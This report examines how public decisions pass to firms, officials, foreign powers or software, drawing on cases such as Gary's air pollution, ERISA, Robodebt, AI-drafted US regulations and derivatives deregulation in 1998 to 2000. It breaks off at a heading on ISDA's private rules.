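# Political displacement from AI: how corporate and geopolitical interests fill gaps in public rule-making

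## Political displacement, governance vacuums and how to recognise them

Political displacement is the movement of a decision from a publicly accountable body to a person, firm, foreign state or machine that the affected public cannot vote out or effectively challenge. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, declined to release its most capable model to the public and instead offered it to some 50 partners it had vetted. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) grants that this may well have been the responsible decision, but objects that a private firm made it alone, without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone.

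The case also shows a difficulty with the definition, because no legislature or agency lost the decision about that model. None had ever made a decision of that kind, so it fell to Anthropic by default. In cases like this, the body that "held" the decision beforehand is the one that had the legal power to make a rule but had not used it. This condition is usually called a governance vacuum, meaning that no public authority has set or enforces a rule on a matter of public consequence.

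A country's public authorities lose control of decisions in three main ways. The first is delegation to machines, where an agency remains legally responsible but software makes the decisions, such as which welfare recipients owe money. The second is private governance, where companies, industry associations or standards bodies write and enforce rules in place of public authorities. For example, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) each publish, in their safety frameworks, which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The third is rule-making by a foreign power, as when one country's export licences determine how much computing power firms in another can buy.

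Displacement can also happen inside ordinary legislation, when elected bodies pass a law but leave some of the decisions to others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, leaves much of its technical content to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Unver (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, argues that this leaves experts to settle questions such as how much risk is acceptable, in forums where industry typically dominates and the people affected have little part.

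Political theory uses a similar phrase differently. Bonnie Honig's *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993) criticises philosophers whose theories, in Honig's reading, try to remove conflict from politics and reduce it to administration and the settling of rights. In this report, political displacement concerns which body makes a given decision, and a decision can pass to a company while people continue to argue about it.

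### Nondecisions: Gary and East Chicago

A rule can be missing because people with power kept the issue from being raised. Political scientists began to suspect this in the 1960s, during a dispute over how to study power in American cities. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by tracking whose proposals succeeded in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method overlooks anyone whose power lies in keeping a subject off the agenda. They wrote, in a sentence reproduced in *Lukes on power* (2010), that a group has power to the extent that it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", whether or not it does so consciously.

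A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave a fuller definition in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. Nondecision-making occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations or instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. The matter never comes up, and the existing state of affairs continues. They distinguished this outcome, a nondecision, from a decision not to act. For example, a council makes a decision when it debates a smoke ordinance and votes it down, but not when nobody proposes one because everybody knows it would fail.

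Their example was a small town where school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values and its custom of settling all town business by unanimous vote. They answered the objection that nobody can observe a nonevent by saying that a researcher can observe the grievance and the obstacles in its way.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) set out to explain why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Crenson first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population explained the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. Lukes gives a detailed account of the study in *Power*, first published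 in 1974.

East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong one and a single dominant company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city and made it prosperous. According to Crenson, the company's reputation was enough for a long time to keep air pollution from being raised in Gary, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists later raised the issue, they could not get U.S. Steel to take a position. One of them remembered executives who would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and thought that an open fight might at least have accomplished something. The issue finally emerged largely because state or federal authorities threatened to act. Crenson argued that even then U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

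Two cities are a small sample, and these two differed in both industry and party politics, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to get less attention as a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, since clean air gives a party machine few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party wanted something to trade for industrial influence. If that pattern held in Gary, the party organisation should have helped the clean air cause a little, which makes the company the more likely source of the delay.

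Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision conflates covert control by somebody with a general tilt in a community's habits that may be nobody's doing. Gary is hard to place in either category, since U.S. Steel mostly did nothing. Lukes thinks the case still shows an exercise of power because it meets two demands. There is good reason to believe that the residents would otherwise have acted differently (people would rather not be poisoned, and similar people in neighbouring East Chicago did act), and there is an identifiable mechanism. He adds the proviso that cleaner air need not have meant unemployment, which is a lot to assume in a steel town. The argument relies mainly on the comparison with East Chicago, and a national policy on a new technology seldom has a similar case to compare it with.

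### Policy drift

A nondecision leaves the law as it was, but the law's effects can still change as the world changes around it. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) calls this drift, which it defines as a change in the operation or effect of a policy without significant change in its structure.

Hacker's worked example is American health insurance. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) to regulate the benefits that employers provide, pensions above all. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Such displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Until then the states alone had regulated private health insurance, and most plans belonged to independent insurers who pooled the risk of illness across many firms. Companies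 now rushed to set up their own plans to escape state rules and share less risk with other firms. Meanwhile the states became the main place where reformers tried to extend health coverage, and the clause increasingly hindered them.

From then on, employers only had to keep Congress from revising the clause. Hacker writes that they did this fairly easily because their lobby was strong, the subject was complex and American institutions are biased towards the status quo.

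Congress voted for the clause, but it never voted to put a large part of the health insurance market beyond the reach of the states that had been regulating it. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) draw the general lesson that inaction by those in authority does not preserve the status quo. They also explain that drift suits those who benefit from it because blocking an update is generally far easier than passing one, and harder for voters to trace to anyone in particular. The losers cannot use the obvious remedy while the old policy stays in place, so they have to build workarounds, which bring complications and create new interests.

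All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Lawmakers may lack a majority or have other priorities, and Hacker accepts that some policy drift is wholly inadvertent.

### When inaction is a choice

A missing rule can be called a choice if four further conditions hold: the people in charge knew of the issue, at least one of them had the power to act, another party's rule took effect instead, and the situation became harder to reverse over time. The first two conditions rule out ignorance and helplessness. The third shows that the decision passed to someone else rather than being postponed. The fourth matters because a delay that a legislature can undo just as easily next year has taken little away from the public. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation,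 describes the extreme case of this fourth condition.

Judged by these conditions, Congress's inaction on ERISA became a choice some years after the law passed. Almost nobody had noticed the preemption clause in 1974, but its effect became clear as state after state ran into it. Congress could have amended the law at any time. Meanwhile, employers set the terms of their plans, and each company that created its own plan gained a reason to defend the exemption. The responsibility lies with the people who sat in Congress once the effect was known.

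Gary is a less complete case of political displacement. Its residents could see the smoke, East Chicago had shown that a city could legislate, and without an ordinance the steelworks effectively set the level of pollution. Gary lost thirteen years of cleaner air, but it kept the power to legislate. Nothing in Crenson's findings suggests that an ordinance was harder to pass in 1962 than in 1949, and the threat of outside action probably made it easier.

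### Regulatory capture

Capture occurs when rules exist but serve the wrong people, unlike nondecisions and drift, where nobody makes or updates the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls this the seminal work on capture. As *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* summarises the theory, politicians who want re-election trade favourable regulation for the help of powerful, concentrated industries. The public loses because each voter has too little at stake to organise. Crenson had noticed the same imbalance in air pollution, where a few companies bore the costs of control and the benefits were spread thinly across the population.

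*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes how industry can also gain influence through regulatory agencies. Congress delegates power to regulators it cannot perfectly monitor, and because they are unelected, their incentives differ from those of the people who appointed them.

Stigler's thesis is so general that any rule a company likes can pass for evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2013) remark that observers often call regulation captured when it disappoints them, and they propose a stricter definition, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Under this definition, regulation is captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show what the public interest was, that regulation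 moved away from it, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

The hardest part of identifying capture is usually establishing what the public interest was. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged. Policy is then captured if it serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. Moss and Carpenter also distinguish degrees of capture. They call it weak when regulation is less useful to the public than it could be but still does more good than harm, and strong when regulation harms the public on balance. They suspect that most regulation, perhaps all, is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

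Where no statute governs AI, the test lacks Carpenter's yardstick, and there may be no regulation for the industry to steer. Gary before 1962 would also fail the test, because U.S. Steel exerted its influence largely by not acting. An industry can therefore get everything it wants from the absence of a rule, but "capture" is the right word only where a public rule exists and someone can show how the industry bent it.

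### Whether there is a vacuum at all

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that AI lacks the public foundations that the internet had. A defence agency set the research agenda for ARPANET, the internet's forerunner; federal agencies defined the protocols; and universities built on them with public money. Companies built on this public work when they arrived in the 1990s. With AI, private firms built the foundations themselves, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim says governments have lost influence over the technology and can no longer see where it is going.

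The 90 percent figure measures who builds AI, not who governs it, and Kim's other comparison illustrates the difference. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without starting rival laboratories. The technology stayed largely in private hands and there was no governance vacuum, so private ownership of AI is not enough to show that one exists.

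Dickinson disputes the idea of a governance vacuum, arguing that general law covers everything, including AI. Tort law compensates people for harm, contract law enforces promises, and criminal law punishes fraud whatever tool the fraudster used. One could add that American law against discrimination in hiring binds an employer whether a manager or a program sorts the applications. Dickinson thinks new statutes aimed at particular technologies usually make matters worse, because legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, the largest companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and cumbersome procedures then keep agencies from updating those rules. On this view, legislation can itself lead to political displacement, since regulators fall back on informal guidance, which is less accountable to the public than proper rule-making.

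This is a serious objection, and it refutes the loose claim that AI is lawless. Courts are public bodies, and legislatures can override most of their decisions, so a dispute resolved by general law remains under public control. Lawmakers may also choose to rely on that law, which in Bachrach and Baratz's terms is a decision. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), so it would be hard to argue that the subject has never come up in Washington.

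But liability mostly works after the event. An injured party has to identify the cause of the injury, prove it and afford a lawyer. Liability gives little guidance on questions that somebody must answer in advance, such as who may use a model that could help an attacker, or how much testing is enough before release. Anthropic made those choices in April 2026. Anyone who claims there is a vacuum therefore has to name the particular matter that no public rule covers, or that is covered only by a rule no one enforces.

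### Four questions

Asking the same four questions about every case helps to determine whether a decision has been displaced, and how badly. Anthropic's restricted release can serve as a test of these questions.

1. **Who held the decision before, and who held it after?** If no public body had acted, the answer to the first half is the body that could have. Here that was Congress, and afterwards the company.
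2. **Did anyone vote for the change?** A vote counts for what the voters could reasonably see in front of them, which is why the vote on ERISA settles less than it seems to. On Anthropic's release nobody voted.
3. **Whom did the new arrangement serve, and on what evidence?** A benefit to a company does not show that the company arranged it, and Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of intent and action applies to any such charge. Keeping the model from the general public may have protected people, and it gave some 50 organisations something their competitors lacked. Stanger offers no evidence that Anthropic acted for its own advantage.
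4. **Could the people affected contest the decision or reverse it?** This covers courts, elections and appeals, and also whether people could find out about the decision and what undoing it would cost. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. According to Stanger, the process for choosing those models is classified and the government will not publish the framework, so a member of the public who wanted to object would first have to guess what the rules were.

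## Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government claimed money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients using a calculation method that the law did not allow. The scheme, known as Robodebt, is a case of delegation to machines. Parliament had set the rule for calculating a person's benefit, and staff at the Department of Human Services (DHS) had applied it case by case until software took over most of their work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), explains how the new system differed from the old one.

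DHS had long compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year staff selected the 20,000 or so files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if that did not explain the difference, asked employers for exact pay records.

Under Robodebt, the government could raise a debt from the tax-office figure alone. It sent recipients a letter with instructions to go online and explain the mismatch. If a person did not reply, failed to explain it or agreed with the figure, the software spread the income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. When this average exceeded what a person could earn while on full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The first batch covered 866,857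 mismatches from three financial years.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. This person correctly declares no income while on benefit and owes nothing. But the tax office has only the yearly total of A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

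| | Actual income | Averaged income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$425 × 13 = A$5,525 |

A second person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the last 13 fortnights and hid the earnings really would owe A$5,525. Both people earned the same amount over the year, so a calculation based only on the yearly total cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one.

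Exact employment dates would have prevented the error in this example, but employers did not have to give the tax office anything more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped people with irregular shifts. Averaging worked worst for people in part-time and casual work. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take such work.

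DHS left recipients to find the mistake. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters because the planned savings depended on people using the website instead of talking to staff. Many letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before.

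Only about 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so the designers had good reason to expect that averaging would be the usual outcome. By late January 2017, according to DHS's own figures, 76 percent of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging. Replying did not always prevent this, because some people logged in and confirmed a correct yearly income without being warned that the software would then average it. DHS could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would raise the false debt in the example to A$6,077.50.

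### The legal advice and the missing legislation

The Department of Social Services (DSS), a second department, was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 its lawyers warned that the law required benefits to be calculated from actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might be inconsistent with this requirement. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed in writing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

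By 3 March the departments had a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. According to the proposal, no legislation was needed and the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved it as part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

So Parliament never voted on averaging, and the ministers in Cabinet approved a document that concealed it. The Royal Commission points out that an honest bill would have had to change the basis of people's entitlement to benefits years after the fact. Such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. By not seeking legislation, the departments skipped the stage at which opponents could have objected.

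In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By Christmas newspapers had reported many demonstrably false debts and, in one report, a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics and insisted that nothing had changed.

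Several public bodies had the chance to stop Robodebt over the next two years:

- **The Commonwealth Ombudsman**, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was lawful. DSS produced new in-house advice that it was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 left the legal question out, and ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.
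- **The Administrative Appeals Tribunal** repeatedly cancelled averaged debts for people who appealed. DHS corrected those individual cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.
- **The departments' own outside lawyers**, the firm Clayton Utz, advised in a draft of August 2018 that the law did not permit averaging. The departments never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

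An appeal process existed throughout, then, but each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the rule in place.

### The Amato case

Two legal challenges in the Federal Court changed the government's position in 2019. During the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers told DHS in March that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the debt to zero instead of defending the method and getting a ruling, hoping this would end the case. It also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

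Victoria Legal Aid brought the second case for Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had received benefits as a student. Centrelink, the benefits service that DHS ran, claimed A$2,754 from Amato, sent eight letters to an old address and then took a tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink asked Amato's former employer and bank for the actual earnings only after Amato sued. Before 2015, staff would have made that enquiry routinely. The correct overpayment was A$1.48, so almost all of the supposed debt came from the method.

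On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on tax-office figures. A week later it conceded Amato's case, including on the penalty and the seizure of the refund. In an order quoted by Information Age, the court described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, this meant repaying A$746 million to some 381,000 people and writing off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives slightly higher figures, with at least A$1.763 billion claimed unlawfully from about 433,000 people, of which the government recovered about A$751 million. Some counts of the victims are higher still, such as Eureka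 Street's 526,000. Robodebt improved the government's budget projections for a few years, but Eureka Street reports that it cost the government A$565.2 million instead of saving A$1.7 billion.

### Settlements and corruption findings

The refunds did not compensate anyone for the harm. A class action led to a first settlement of A$112 million in 2021. Labor then won the 2022 election after promising a royal commission, and the inquiry disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported the much more serious claim that officials had known the scheme broke the law or had not cared whether it was lawful. Two claimants tried to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

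Most eligible claimants can either take a fixed payment, of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their claim assessed individually. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, reported in October 2026 that the lawyers running the settlement expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, almost 12 years after the mass letters began. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

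The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), as Monash Lens reported in *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In findings published on 11 March 2026, the NACC concluded that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS staff in 2015 during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot admit key statements from its investigation and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

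Morrison's responsibility remains in dispute. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier legal advice and did not ask why the new proposal contradicted it. SBS reports in *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* that the NACC made no corruption finding against him and attributed his failure to notice the problem to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this clears him of misleading Cabinet. Either way, he was the minister in charge of the benefits law, and he took a plan to Cabinet that broke it. No individual has faced a criminal trial for the scheme as a result of the NACC's investigation.

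### Programmers as policy-makers

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described a similar problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), years before Robodebt. She argued that programmers make policy when they turn law into code. A caseworker can use judgement or ask a supervisor when a rule is vague, but a program needs exact instructions, so the programmer has to settle whatever the law leaves open and may also misread the law. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007.

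An American agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a binding rule. A programmer can change the rule in code without either step, and the agency's own leaders may not notice. Citron therefore wanted systems to record which rules they had applied in each case, and agencies to open their code to outside scrutiny.

Robodebt fits this account only in part. Some of its faults were the kind of programming errors that Citron had in mind. For example, the software sometimes counted earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But officials chose averaging as a policy, against the advice of lawyers. DHS ran a manual version in 2015, before the online system existed, and a clerk with a calculator would have arrived at the same false debt of A$5,525. So the decision about how to prove a debt passed from Parliament to a group of officials,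 and the software let them apply their rule to hundreds of thousands of people with hardly any staff who might have noticed the mistakes.

Citron's remedies are still relevant because the debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the sum. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended similar measures. It wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

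The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that passing a law first is not enough. From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a whole year's childcare allowance over a minor paperwork error. From 2013 it selected claims for checking with a self-learning model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authority read the childcare benefits statute as requiring full repayment, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, so Dutch parents had less chance than Australian ones of winning in court. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed legislators and judges as well as officials, and the government resigned in January 2021.

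### The case for delegation

Officials can also be inconsistent and harsh, and in some tasks a statistical model makes measurably better predictions, so these scandals do not show that officials decide better than software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, tested this on bail decisions in New York City, where judges have to predict whether a defendant will turn up in court if released. The researchers trained a model on records of arrests there from 2008 to 2013 and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

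Nobody knows whether the defendants judges jailed would have turned up in court. But cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the defendants lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is on record. They had the model choose more people to jail from this group until the total matched a stricter judge's, then compared the results.

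The model did much better. In the researchers' simulation of a full policy, it cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed court dates. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. If anything like this held in practice, leaving bail entirely to judges would mean jailing many people for no benefit.

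These gains were simulated, however, and no judge used the model. Real courts may benefit much less from such tools. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, where a law required judges to consider a simpler risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Before delegating decisions to a model, a responsible agency would do what the researchers in the bail study did and compare the model with the people it might replace, on a question that has a recorded answer. DHS put Robodebt's online system into full operation without properly evaluating the pilot. The public still has to choose whether to use the bail model's better predictions to reduce missed court dates or to jail fewer people. If a legislature makes that choice and defendants can challenge the result, a model can make the predictions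 without any political displacement.

### From applying rules to drafting them

Robodebt's software applied a rule that people had written, but American agencies have since begun to use AI to write rules and decide which to cut. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to find regulations that no statute required. The team hoped to eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules, and the housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations. Reuters reported in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

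The Department of Transportation went further and planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini model. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, in an article that Salon reprinted as *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026). The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work (Ascher, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, 2026). The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished that January.

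According to meeting notes seen by ProPublica, Zerzan said "We want good enough" and that a rule did not even have to be very good. Some of his staff were alarmed, because the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding. In the plan's favor, much of a federal regulation is routine explanatory text, and slow rule-making can leave people unprotected for years while an agency works on replacing an outdated safety rule.

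Formally, drafting with AI displaces nobody. An official still has to approve the text, the public can normally comment on it, and a court can strike it down if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency must also give reasons when it repeals a rule, so the same safeguard covers AI-assisted repeals. Much depends on how closely people read the draft. If AI drafts a text in 20 minutes and a specialist spends three months checking it, the specialist has made the decisions. If the whole process has to finish in 30 days, some of the choices in the draft may get no human attention. Approval is a weak safeguard when the people who give it do not know what is in the text, and it did not prevent Robodebt, which Australia's Cabinet had approved.

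Courts might catch bad transport rules faster than they caught Robodebt, because the companies that must follow transport rules usually have lawyers, and many of the people who received Robodebt letters did not. But a company has no reason to sue over a rule that is too weak, and passengers may not discover the problem until there is an accident. Agencies could also become unable to take the work back if they lose the specialists who can write rules without AI, which would support the argument that such delegation is a permanent loss of public control.

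By the summer of 2026 the debate had turned to whether agencies could defend such rules. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern in July that AI would make agency decisions harder to explain. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reported that former federal officials warned in August that courts might overturn agency actions taken with AI's help. An agency that loses such a case may have to start the rule again, in which case using AI would have saved no time.

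## Derivatives trading in the United States, 1998 to 2010

In 1998 and again in 2000, the US Congress voted to stop the Commodity Futures Trading Commission from writing rules for the fast-growing market in over-the-counter derivatives. For most of the next decade, the banks that dominated the market also wrote most of its rules.

This section covers over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties arrange privately instead of trading on a public exchange. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a currency or a loan. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on those changes.

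### How a credit default swap works

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a borrower defaults. Suppose a pension fund owns a US$10 million bond and worries that the issuer will default. A bank offers five years of protection for US$100,000 a year, or 1 percent of the bond's face value. If the issuer doesn't default in that time, the bank earns US$500,000. If the issuer defaults after two payments and the bond is then worth US$4 million, the bank pays the fund US$10 million and takes the bond. The bank has then lost US$5.8 million, after counting the US$200,000 in fees that the fund paid. Those fees are the fund's only loss.

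The contract may also protect the fund before any default. If the bond's market price drops to US$7 million, for example, the fund might be able to demand US$3 million from the bank as collateral.

Such a swap resembles insurance, but *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, describes two large differences. First, anyone could buy a swap on a bond they did not own, whereas people cannot insure a neighbour's car. If nine speculators bought the same protection as the pension fund, the default of a single US$10 million bond would cost the bank about US$60 million before fees. Second, insurers have to set money aside for claims, but the bank could collect US$1 million a year from its ten customers and reserve nothing.

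### The 1998 paper and the moratorium

In 1974 Congress required futures and options on almost every commodity to trade on regulated exchanges, and created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to supervise them. Private trading in swaps grew rapidly in the 1980s. On a plain reading, the law appeared to cover these contracts too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*. In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps between large or sophisticated parties from most of its rules if the terms were not standardised, but kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation.

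Some users then lost a great deal of money, including Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after speculating in derivatives. The same year the GAO, the investigative office of Congress, recommended federal regulation of the safety and soundness of all major dealers. Legislation failed amid intense lobbying by the dealers and opposition from Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan.

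On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, now chaired by the lawyer Brooksley Born, returned to the subject with *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which an agency uses to invite comments before proposing any rule. The CFTC asked whether it should change its requirements on matters such as dealers' capital, record-keeping and the reporting of trades. It wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was equally open to loosening its rules or leaving some matters to self-regulation. Every existing exemption stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

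Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced their "grave concerns" the same day and proposed that Congress stop the CFTC from acting. Their main argument was that the CFTC's action could put the legality of swaps in doubt. The SEC explained in testimony that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures or commodity options. But the law generally prohibited futures trading outside an exchange, so a party losing money on a swap might ask a court to declare it void. The Treasury Department told Congress that the paper had cast a "shadow of regulatory uncertainty" over a thriving market.

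This was a real problem, and it explains why a list of questions could alarm people. But Congress could have solved it by declaring existing swaps enforceable, while leaving the CFTC free to write rules for new ones. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), Born objected that the bill before the House would prevent the CFTC from acting even in an emergency.

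Two months later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to default. It held derivatives with a face value of US$1.25 trillion but had less than US$5 billion of capital (Born, 2011, *Foreword*). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners because it feared for the financial system. A few weeks later, Congress nevertheless passed the moratorium on CFTC rules as part of a large spending act. In 2025, some members similarly tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill.

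### The 2000 Act

Born left the CFTC in 1999. Later that year the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, unanimously advised Congress to exclude most over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's authority. Lawrence Summers, who had succeeded Rubin at the Treasury, chaired the group. Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The Act also exempted much of the trade in energy derivatives, although the group had advised against excluding contracts on commodities in finite supply.

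The Act removed the market from CFTC and SEC oversight, except that the SEC could still pursue fraud in derivatives based on securities. According to the text on Justia, it also overrode state and local laws on gaming and "bucket shops" for the swaps it covered, apart from general laws against fraud. Bucket shops were offices where customers bet on share prices without buying any shares. A credit default swap on a bond the buyer doesn't own is a similar bet, so without the override a state court might have refused to enforce it. New York's insurance department had already decided in June 2000 that such swaps were not insurance, which removed another possible basis for state supervision.

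Congress had far more warning about derivatives than it had about health plans when it passed the ERISA clause in 1974. It had the GAO's recommendation and the near-collapse of a hedge fund. The House approved an earlier version of the bill by 377 votes to 4. But credit default swaps were still a small part of the market, so few members probably foresaw what they were exempting. In ordinary policy drift, an agency can sometimes update its rules as conditions change. After 2000, however large the swaps market became, the CFTC could not do that for swaps unless Congress passed another law.

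### ISDA's private rules

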